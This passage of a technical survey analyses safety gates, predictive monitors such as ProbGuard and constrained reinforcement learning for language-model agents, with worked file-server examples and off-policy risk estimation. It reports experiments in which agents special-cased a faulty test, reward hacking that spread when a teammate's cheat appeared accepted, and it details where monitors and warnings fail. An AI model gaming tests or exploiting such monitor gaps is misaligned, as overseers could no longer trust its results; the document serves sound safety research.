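The smaller judge stopped almost all attacks, but mainly by blocking most calls. In 560 episodes where no attack succeeded with or without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

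Ray then reran the other 389 episodes and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22.

Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. This is plausible, but some of those attacks may have succeeded by chance. Without a gate, 45 of the 389 attacks succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second, so outcomes also varied between runs under the same conditions. Comparing two ungated runs attack by attack would show how many outcomes change by chance. The proof about systems A and B doesn't depend on these results.

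### Gates that ordinary logs can evaluate

The problem disappears if the episode ends at the first block. Until then, the transcript is the same as it would be without a gate, provided the gate adds no message when it allows a call. An engineer can therefore cut each log from an ungated run at the first call the gate would block, then count the harm before the cut and the tasks left unfinished.

*ToolSafe* (2026) compares guardrails for tool-using agents and finds that ending the run when a guardrail detects an attack noticeably reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed. Returning feedback to the agent improves both safety and task completion.

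Another option is to remove the blocked proposal from the transcript and let the model choose again. If $A(h)$ is the set of permitted actions after history $h$, the agent's next action has the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\sum_{b\in A(h)}\pi(b\mid h)}\qquad\text{for } a\in A(h).$$

If the gate hides each rejected proposal and asks the agent again, every transcript it produces could also occur without the gate. Logs collected without the gate therefore carry information about these transcripts, though perhaps very little if the agent rarely chooses a permitted action. But the agent never learns why its plan isn't working, and a model that runs without randomness will repeat the same blocked proposal every time.

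### A risk forecast learned from the agent's own behaviour

Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, a paper they revised in 2026, present a monitor that tries to warn an agent before it does harm. As in Baheri and Wei's method, the state consists of predicates, here for instance "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". An engineer records traces of the agent at work and counts how often each state follows each other state. With $n_{ij}$ observed transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ transitions from $i$ in total, and $k_i$ possible next states, the estimate is

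$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

The added 1 gives a nonzero probability to transitions that the engineer considers possible but the traces don't contain. The result is a Markov chain, a model like an MDP but without actions. From each state, the monitor calculates the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold $\theta$, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the chain gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe. With $\theta=0.9$, the agent receives a warning that contains the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

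Because the chain has no actions, it describes the agent and the environment together. Write $w(h\mid i)$ for the share of visits to state $i$ that came with history $h$, and $Q(j\mid h,a)$ for the environment's response. With more and more traces, the estimate approaches

$$\hat P(j\mid i)\;\to\sum_{h:\,\varphi(h)=i}w(h\mid i)\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q(j\mid h,a),$$

where $\varphi(h)$ gives the values of the predicates after $h$. The policy cancels out of a table that lists each action separately, if the state contains everything relevant. Here it remains, so the forecast is policy-specific even in a perfectly Markov environment.

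### Where the accuracy bound uses the Markov property

Wang and Wei prove that, with enough traces, the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour follows a Markov chain over the predicates. Enough visits to each state then bring every estimated transition probability close to its true value. The conditioning number $B$, calculated from the chain, limits how much small errors in these probabilities can grow over a long run. If each transition probability is accurate to within $\varepsilon/B$, the estimated probability of staying safe is accurate to within $\varepsilon$.

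That first assumption is hard to satisfy when the agent reads its whole history, because the predicates have to include everything in the transcript that affects the agent's choices and everything that affects the environment's response.

Suppose an agent on the file server runs up to ten commands, and the predicates record only whether the directory and an intact copy exist. In half of the episodes, the user's opening message makes the agent cautious, and it runs ten harmless commands without making a backup. In the other half, it deletes the directory immediately, and the episode ends. The logs contain eleven visits to (present, no copy) for every deletion, so the chain gives a loss probability of $1/11$ per command. Over ten commands, this is $1-(10/11)^{10}\approx 61\%$, although the true risk is 50%. After one harmless command, the true risk is zero because only the cautious agent gets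 that far, but the chain still gives 58% for the remaining nine.

Wang and Wei acknowledge that predicates which omit relevant history can bias the estimates, and that their bound doesn't cover such errors.

### What a warning does to the forecast

Wang and Wei collect all traces before deployment and don't update the chain while the monitor is running, so the chain describes an agent that has never received a warning. The forecast can be accurate up to the first warning and wrong afterwards.

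For example, suppose an agent without a backup deletes the directory with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise runs *back up*, which succeeds 90% of the time. Once a copy exists, the data is safe. The probability of eventually losing the data is $0.2/(1-0.08)\approx 21.7\%$, so with $\theta=0.9$ the monitor warns the agent. If warnings reduce the probability of a deletion to 0.02, the true risk falls to 2.2%, but the monitor's forecast stays at 21.7%.

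Learning a new chain from episodes with warnings doesn't solve the problem. The new chain gives a 97.8% probability of staying safe, which is above the threshold, so the monitor stops warning the agent and the risk returns to 21.7%. The engineer would have to keep the rule for issuing warnings fixed and use the new chain only to measure the rule's effect. A predicate for "already warned" would also help, but the agent may react differently to a third warning than to the first.

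*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reactions to warnings are hard to predict. The researchers gave agents access to forecasts of an action's consequences. On a set of digital office tasks, agents changed their action in 88% to 95% of the cases measured after a forecast, but safety improved in at most 20%. Some safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the content of the forecasts, so the accuracy of a warning doesn't determine its effect.

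### How ProbGuard performed

Wang and Wei tested their monitor on a GPT-4o mini agent in a household simulation:

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

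These rates were measured with the monitor running, so they include the effect of the agent's reactions and don't depend on the chain being accurate. Warning the agent preserved far more of its work than stopping it did. But 14.1% of outcomes were unsafe with $\theta=0.9$, so the threshold did not work as a 10% limit on risk. Even a perfect forecast couldn't guarantee such a limit, because the agent can ignore the warning.

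The monitor also ran on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios. At $\theta=0.3$ it raised no false alarms, and the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest lead, 38.66 seconds, required $\theta=0.7$, where the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%.

Each chain came from only 30 traces. To keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household agent. A weaker version, which covers only the probability the monitor checks, requires between 185 and 1,016 for the driving system. Wang and Wei say they deliberately used few traces because they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains. Even an error of 0.1 would be too large to distinguish the 0.86 in the stove example from the threshold of 0.9.

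### Violation rates that depend on the transcript

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how far an agent's behaviour can shift when only its transcript changes. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special code for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

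Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. In teams whose record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted. In another experiment, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the text around it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the decision lowered this to 68%.

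An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat gives agents a working method as well as a sign of what the team tolerates. No one has tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent continued from written notes alone, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

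In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in those networks. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

These experiments concern teammates' cheats and a single kind of task, so they don't measure how an agent reacts when a gate blocks its own call. But they show that a model's violation rate can vary even when its weights are fixed, so a rate measured on transcripts without refusals may be far off once refusals appear.

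### Recalibrating after each change

Gates with conformal thresholds have the same problem, because their guarantee depends on calibration data from the same source as future violations. If the violations an agent proposes after a refusal get lower risk scores than those in the calibration data, the gate misses more of them than the guarantee allows.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, solve a similar problem for self-driving cars. A car must keep a safe distance from the path it predicts for a pedestrian, but the pedestrian reacts to the car. Data recorded under one driving plan therefore doesn't calibrate the next. Their method proceeds in rounds. After driving with plan $\pi_j$, they calculate the distance $q_j$ within which pedestrians stay of their predicted paths with the required probability.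 Before changing the plan, they add a margin for the pedestrians' reaction:

$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert.$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift when the plan changes by a given amount. For a gate, the agent corresponds to the pedestrian, and the gate's threshold and messages correspond to the plan. But nobody has derived a useful $\beta$ for a language model, and one added line changed the copying rate of Vaid's agents by 28 percentage points. Without such a limit, an engineer has to collect new episodes after every change to the gate, even to the wording of its messages.

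## Do limits on expected cost still hold?

Shields and gates check an agent's actions while it runs. Constrained training tries to produce an agent that rarely causes harm in the first place. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which is an MDP with a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action as well as a reward $r(s,a)$. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within a limit $d$:

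$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le d,\qquad V_c^\pi=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\Big],$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. A guarantee about $V_c^\pi$ is policy-specific, so a developer has to establish it again after retraining.

### From histories to frequencies

The expected cost depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

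$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}^\pi(S_t=s,A_t=a),\qquad V_c^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

In an MDP, every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) takes this result from Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman extend it to infinite state spaces in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022).

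The proof for finitely many states is short. Let $\rho$ be the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ that reads its whole history, and let $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action,

$$\rho(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

with $\mu$ the distribution of the starting state. Now define a memoryless policy that takes each action as often as $\pi$ does on average in that state:

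$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}.$$

Substituting $\rho(s,a)=\rho(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)$ turns the first equation into one for $\rho(s)$ alone, which the occupancy measure of $\tilde\pi$ also satisfies. For $\gamma<1$ this equation has only one solution, because the difference $D$ between any two solutions would satisfy $\sum_s|D(s)|\le\gamma\sum_s|D(s)|$, so it must be zero. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, expected reward and expected cost. For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the counterpart may also need to depend on the step number, as in the construction in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022).

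The result also makes CMDPs easy to solve. The equation for $\rho(s')$, known as the flow constraint, is linear in $\rho$, and so are the expected reward and cost. The best policy therefore comes from a linear programme:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d\ \text{ and the flow constraint.}$$

*Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that the solution may have to randomise. Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, whether to delete a directory. Deleting it earns a reward of 1 and loses one file on average, while leaving it alone earns and loses nothing. If the average loss is limited to half a file per episode, the best policy deletes the directory in half of the episodes.

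### One coin or two

Two policies with the same state-action frequencies can still produce different episodes. Suppose an agent on the file server always runs three checks and then deletes a directory, which ends the episode. If none of the checks changes the state and $\gamma=0.9$, its occupancy is $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ for checking and 0.729 for deleting. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy deletes with probability $0.729/3.439\approx 21\%$ at every step, including the first. Both policies have the same expected cost if the cost depends only on the state and action, but the memoryless one often breaks the rule "Run three checks before deleting". Laroche and colleagues use a similar example to stress that the two policies produce different distributions over whole episodes.

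The difference also matters when total cost is the only concern. Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the agent can take a safe action with cost 0 or a risky action with cost 1. One agent flips a coin at the start and then takes either two risky or two safe actions. Another flips a coin at each step to choose that step's action.

| Policy | Total cost 0 | Total cost 1 | Total cost 2 | Mean |
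|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for the episode | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A new coin at each step | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

At each step, both agents take the risky action with probability 1/2, so their occupancy measures are equal and any limit on expected cost either allows both agents or rules out both. But the first agent incurs both costs in half of its episodes, and the second in only a quarter. Agents that read a transcript can easily behave like the first one, because a single early message may make them more likely to take risky actions for the rest of the episode.

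One way to count such episodes more heavily is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst half of episodes, it equals 2 with one coin and 1.5 with two. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) studies constraints on such risk measures, but these constraints also allow some high-cost episodes.

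### A budget for every episode

The one-coin agent bases its second action on the cost it has already incurred, which the state omits. If the state includes that cost, the memoryless counterpart takes a second risky action exactly when it took the first, and the two agents again have the same distribution of total costs.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this idea to train agents under a limit that applies to each episode. They add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $d$, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

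$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ adjusts the budget for discounting. Costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below zero, it stays there, and the learner receives an infinite penalty instead of its usual reward. If the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any nonzero chance of an infinite penalty would make the expectation infinite.

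A computer has to use a finite penalty, so a policy that very rarely exceeds its cost budget may still be optimal. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as the penalty grows. In their experiments, however, very large penalties produced more outliers, probably for numerical reasons.

The tests covered 100 episodes for each of five training runs per method. On a pendulum swing-up task, agents trained with the added budget stayed within it in every test episode, while standard methods for CMDPs exceeded it in some. With a double pendulum, the standard methods met the limit on average, but their costs were low from some starting positions and far too high from others. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with the new method. The new method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

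A program can subtract each cost from the remaining budget in any environment, Markov or not, provided it observes the cost when it occurs. It can do this for money spent, but damage to a backup may go unnoticed until someone tries to restore it. However, the result that the best policy needs only the state and the remaining budget requires the two together to be Markov.

### When the observed state leaves something out

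Now suppose a constrained learner on the file server records only that a backup has been confirmed. In half of the episodes, a file was edited afterwards, and the transcript shows the edit. As before, deleting after an edit loses data half of the time. The agent either deletes the directory or does nothing, and the episode ends. Three policies then look identical to the learner:

| Policy | Episodes with a deletion | Episodes with data loss |
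|---|---|---|
| Deletes only if there was no edit | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 12.5% |
| Deletes only after an edit | 50% | 25% |

All three policies have the same frequencies of observed states and actions, but their expected costs differ, so the equivalence fails and the linear programme has no correct cost to use for a deletion. An engineer with logs from the coin-flipping agent would estimate a loss rate of 25% per deletion. With a limit of 12.5% per episode, the programme would accept any policy that deletes in half of the episodes, including the third one, which loses data twice as often as the limit allows. If the missing fact affects the next observed state, the flow constraint fails too, because no single $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is right for every policy.

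Forcing the agent to use only the observed state removes this disagreement between policies but doesn't restore the linear programme. If two hidden states $s$ and $s'$ look the same, the agent must choose each action with the same probability in both, so

$$\rho(s,a)\,\rho(s')=\rho(s',a)\,\rho(s).$$

This equation multiplies unknowns together. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes the feasible frequencies with polynomial equations and inequalities of this kind. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) then uses a polynomial programme to search for the best policy. The linear programme for MDPs is a special case of this programme.

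### Why penalties can still work

Most constrained training doesn't solve a linear programme. It subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ of this penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-d),\qquad\lambda\ge 0.$$

If the measured cost is above the limit, the training program increases $\lambda$, and otherwise it reduces it. This approach relies on strong duality, which means that some weight makes the best penalised value equal to the best reward within the limit:

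$$\max_{\pi:\,V_c^\pi\le d}V_r^\pi=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The usual proof of duality for MDPs uses the linear programme, but duality requires only that the achievable pairs of expected cost and expected reward form a convex set. This holds even without the Markov property. If the agent follows one policy for the whole episode with probability $\kappa$ and another otherwise, its expected cost and reward are the corresponding weighted averages of the two policies' values, because expectations are linear.

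The agent doesn't even have to remember which policy it drew. If policy $\pi_i$ has weight $\kappa_i$, one history-dependent policy produces exactly the same episodes:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h_t)=\frac{\sum_i\kappa_i\,\pi_i(a\mid h_t)\prod_{k<t}\pi_i(a_k\mid h_k)}{\sum_i\kappa_i\prod_{k<t}\pi_i(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The products measure how well each policy explains the actions so far. The environment's probabilities cancel, just as the policy cancelled out of the transition probabilities in an MDP.

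Let $F(x)$ be the best expected reward with a cost limit of $x$. Mixing makes $F$ concave, so a straight line touches it at $d$ and never lies below it. If the line has slope $\lambda^*$, every policy satisfies

$$V_r^\pi\le F(V_c^\pi)\le F(d)+\lambda^*(V_c^\pi-d).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\le F(d)$, and the best penalised value is at least $F(d)$ for every multiplier. The line could be vertical if $d$ were the lowest achievable cost. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit.

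Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, prove that strong duality holds and a best policy exists whenever the limit is achievable. Their result covers discounted costs in partially observable environments, including those with a single agent. They assume countably many observations, finitely many actions, bounded constraint costs, and an objective whose cost per step is bounded from below. They need Slater's condition only to show that a best multiplier exists. A text-based agent can meet the conditions on observations and actions, since there are countably many finite texts and a length limit makes the set of actions finite. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a similar mixing argument for limits on the probability of breaking a constraint.

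The argument requires policies that can randomise and use memory. In the deletion example with a limit of half a file, a deterministic agent must leave the directory alone and gets no reward, but the best penalised value is still 0.5. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the usual proof doesn't carry over to deterministic policies, and closes the gap only under an extra condition on continuous spaces. A language model that always picks its most probable token is deterministic. Even a model that samples may not be able to represent the mixture exactly.

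Finding the right multiplier isn't enough to keep the cost within the limit. In the deletion example, $\lambda^*=1$, and deleting and doing nothing both have a penalised reward of zero, apart from the constant $\lambda^* d$. So a learner may end up always deleting, or it may alternate between the two as the multiplier moves up and down. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds only the average cost over all the policies that training produces, and leaves guarantees for the final policy to future work. For this bound to apply in deployment, a developer would have to save every policy and draw one at random for each episode.

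### Gradients can ignore the state, but critics can't

Many training methods change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that reduces expected penalised cost. They can estimate this direction from complete episodes without knowing the state. The probability of an episode is

$$\Pr{}_\theta(h_T)=\Pr(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),$$

and only the factors $\pi_\theta$ depend on $\theta$. If $C$ is the total cost of the episode, differentiating its expectation gives

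$$\nabla_\theta V_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[C\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

An average over freshly sampled episodes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient in any environment, Markov or not. If the agent reads only a summary, the formula still holds with the summary in place of $h_t$, as long as the program that computes the summary doesn't depend on $\theta$. But the estimate is noisy, because a cost late in the episode changes the credit for every earlier action.

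To reduce the noise, many methods train a second model, the critic, to predict the remaining cost. The critic often learns by bootstrapping, which means the target for its current prediction includes its own next prediction. With a summary $z_t$, the simplest target is $c_t+\gamma V(z_{t+1})$, which can hide the information the agent needs.

Suppose an agent edits a file in half of its episodes and does harmless work in the others. In every episode, it then lists the directory and deletes it. The deletion costs 0.5 on average if there was an edit and nothing otherwise, but the critic's summary includes only the latest command. With $\gamma=1$, the critic correctly predicts an average cost of 0.25 after the listing. It uses this prediction as the target for both first steps, so it predicts 0.25 after either one. Averaging over complete episodes would instead give 0.5 after an edit and 0 after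 harmless work. Training an agent with this critic would therefore not discourage the edit.

Practitioners can mix short and long targets with a parameter that also has the name $\lambda$ but is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. At $\lambda=0$ the critic bootstraps after one step, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses the complete episode. If $k$ uninformative steps separate the edit from the deletion and the critic knows the step number, the prediction after an edit is

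$$0.25+0.25\,\lambda^k.$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, this is 0.49 for one intermediate step, close to the true 0.5. For fifty steps it is only 0.27, so the critic misses almost all of the extra risk. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a control problem solved exactly. The excess from bootstrapping barely changed as $\lambda$ rose to 0.95, then vanished by 0.99. The paper concludes that no value of $\lambda$ is safe in general, because the right one depends on how long the environment's memory lasts.

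Disagreement between settings is also a sign that the observations are not Markov. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proves that predictions for different values of $\lambda$ agree for every policy if the observations are Markov. If the observations are not Markov, the predictions generally differ. They can still agree for a particular policy by coincidence, but small random changes to that policy will almost surely make them differ.

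A critic that reads the complete transcript avoids this source of bias in principle. It must also predict cost, and a summary that suffices for predicting reward may not suffice for predicting cost. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) defines its summaries independently of the penalty multiplier, so the learner doesn't need a new summary each time the multiplier changes. Whatever critic a developer uses, measuring cost directly on complete episodes keeps bootstrapping errors out of the constraint check.

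### Treating every history as a state

Any partially observed system becomes an MDP if its full histories serve as the states. Zaccaria and colleagues turn this MDP into a CMDP by adding costs. The cost of action $a$ after history $h$ is the average over the hidden states that are still possible:

$$c(h,a)=\sum_s b_h(s)\,c(s,a),$$

where $b_h$ is the belief after $h$. Every history-dependent policy is memoryless in this model, and its expected reward and cost are the same as in the original environment. The occupancy equivalence then holds trivially, and the linear programme is valid again, but it needs a separate variable for every history and action.

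The construction shows that a best policy exists if the limit is achievable, but it helps little with learning one, because long histories almost never repeat. With four commands and two possible outputs for each, there are $8^{20}\approx 10^{18}$ twenty-step histories.

Many learning guarantees become more precise with the number of visits $n$ to a state and action. For a probability of harm, a standard error bound that holds with 95% confidence is

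$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

After 10,000 visits, the error in an estimated probability is at most 1.4 percentage points. After a single visit, the bound is 1.36, which is useless because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Most histories have no visits. The theorem is still true for the model with histories as states, but its bound doesn't rule anything out.

To get states that recur, Zaccaria and colleagues keep only the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations. This works if old information loses its influence. Their condition, filter stability, requires a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 such that appending the same action and observation to any two histories shrinks the distance between their beliefs by at least the factor $1-\kappa$. Replacing the full history with the window then changes the expected reward and the expected cost by at most

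$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A weaker form of the occupancy equivalence also holds. For every policy that reads the full history, some policy that reads only the window has the same expected reward and cost in the simplified model, to within $\delta(l)$. If a developer lowers the limit in the simplified model from $d$ to $d-\delta(l)$, any policy that meets the stricter limit there also meets the original limit in the real environment.

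A small margin can require a long window. With $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and costs of at most 1 per step, $\delta(l)$ falls below 0.1 only at $l=11$. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with five observations and four moves, where a window of that length would have about $10^{15}$ possible values. They evaluated each policy by exact calculation in the simplified model and found that longer windows brought the average reward and cost closer to their targets.

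The file server with the truthful backup tool fails the stability condition for every $\kappa$. If *work* prints the same output whether or not a backup has succeeded, the beliefs after a history with a successful backup and a history without one stay equally far apart, however often the agent repeats *work*. An agent whose window has lost the backup message therefore can't rely on later observations to make up for the loss.

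### Constrained training of language models

Several recent methods train language models or their agents for safety or within a budget, but they limit different things. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, set no limit. Their method, MOSAIC, trains a model to plan, optionally run a written safety check, and then act or refuse. The model produces four complete episodes for each task. A second language model compares them in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and each win adds to an episode's reward. The reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for excessive length.

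The training algorithm compares the four episodes with one another and needs no critic, so it avoids the bootstrapping bias. Judging whole episodes also lets the method distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that stops only after it has started to follow a malicious instruction. But because the comparison is relative, the least harmful episode gets the most points for safety even if all four are harmful.

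Training with MOSAIC's reward made one model safer and another less safe. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while that of Phi-4, which was more cautious to begin with, rose from 0.06 to 0.09. On another benchmark, malicious instructions placed directly in Phi-4's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. Phi-4 also became more willing to do harmless tasks, refusing 19% of them, down from 43%. A constraint on measured harm would have increased the weight on safety if Phi-4 had exceeded the limit, but MOSAIC's reward does not adjust that weight.

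*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) imposes explicit constraints and uses Lagrange multipliers under Slater's condition. The constraints apply to expected safety, which is an average over prompts and responses.

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) minimise the average cost of answering questions with LLM agents while keeping reliability above a target. They leave the language models unchanged and train a small network that decides, for up to four rounds, whether to accept a cheap model's answer, accept an expensive model's answer, or try again. The system may return several answers, and in at least 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the target, these must include the correct answer if any sequence of choices would have produced it. The method reduced costs by up to 30% compared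 with other cost-aware approaches.

The critic used in training bootstraps from partial observations, so its estimates may be biased. However, Si and colleagues set the final threshold on a separate set of questions, counting each complete question as one data point, so this calibration doesn't need the Markov property within an episode. It does require future questions to come from the same source as the calibration questions. If they do, a biased critic would raise costs but wouldn't invalidate the reliability target. The target is an average over all questions, so a system could meet a 90% target while failing every question of a type that makes up a tenth of the total.

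Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, apply a limit to each episode. They train language models to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens, and an answer earns its reward only if it stays within the budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[R\cdot\mathbf{1}[C\le d]\Big],$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and cost of the episode. This objective is defined for whole episodes, so it doesn't depend on a Markov state. But a model that is far too wordy at first would earn almost no reward and so have little to learn from. The training program therefore starts with a looser budget and tightens it as the model improves, always choosing the budget closest to the target at which the model still succeeds often enough. In one example, a model that initially explained a discount in several sentences ended up writing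 only "100*.7=70".

Even so, the objective doesn't guarantee that every episode stays within the budget. An episode that exceeds it earns zero, the same as a wrong answer within the budget, so the objective doesn't reward the model for saving tokens on a problem it can't solve within the budget. The surrounding program can enforce a token limit by stopping the model there. But if the limit is on lost files, a zero reward comes after the files are gone, so a gate has to block the deletion before it happens.

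## Can safety be estimated from logs when no history repeats?

A developer who retrains an agent or replaces its language model needs a new estimate of how often it causes harm. Running the new agent to find out may cause that harm. Logs of the old agent are safe to study, but the new agent will act differently, and its transcripts will almost never match a logged one. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate one policy's results from another policy's episodes, and it doesn't need matching transcripts if the analyst can weight each logged episode correctly.

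### Weighting whole episodes

Let $\pi_b$ be the old policy, $\pi_e$ the new one, and $C$ a marker that equals 1 if the episode's record shows harm. Under either policy, the probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Dividing one product by the other gives the weight

$$w(h_T)=\frac{\Pr(o_0)\prod_t\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{\Pr(o_0)\prod_t\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

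The environment's probabilities cancel even though each of them may depend on the full history. The weighted average over the old agent's episodes is therefore the new agent's risk:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_b}[w\,C]=\sum_{h_T}\Pr{}^{\pi_b}(h_T)\,w(h_T)\,C(h_T)=\sum_{h_T}\Pr{}^{\pi_e}(h_T)\,C(h_T)=\Pr{}^{\pi_e}(\text{harm}).$$

This method is called importance sampling, and it doesn't require the Markov property. It gives the right answer in the previous section's example, where half of the episodes contain an edit. An agent that flips a coin to decide whether to delete loses data in 12.5% of episodes. Suppose that agent produced the logs, and the new agent deletes exactly when there was an edit. Logged episodes that match the new agent's behaviour get the weight $1/0.5=2$, and all others get 0. Every loss follows an edit and a deletion, so every loss gets the weight 2 and the estimate is $2\times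 12.5\%=25\%$, which is the true rate. If the new agent instead deletes only when there was no edit, every loss gets the weight 0, and the estimate is correctly 0%.

The developer needs the probability of each logged action under both policies. If the new policy is a language model, the developer can compute its probabilities from the logged transcripts without executing any actions. Many different texts can express the same command, so the probability of a command is the sum of the probabilities of those texts, which is hard to compute. The derivation also works if the exact text counts as the action, but the weights then vary more.

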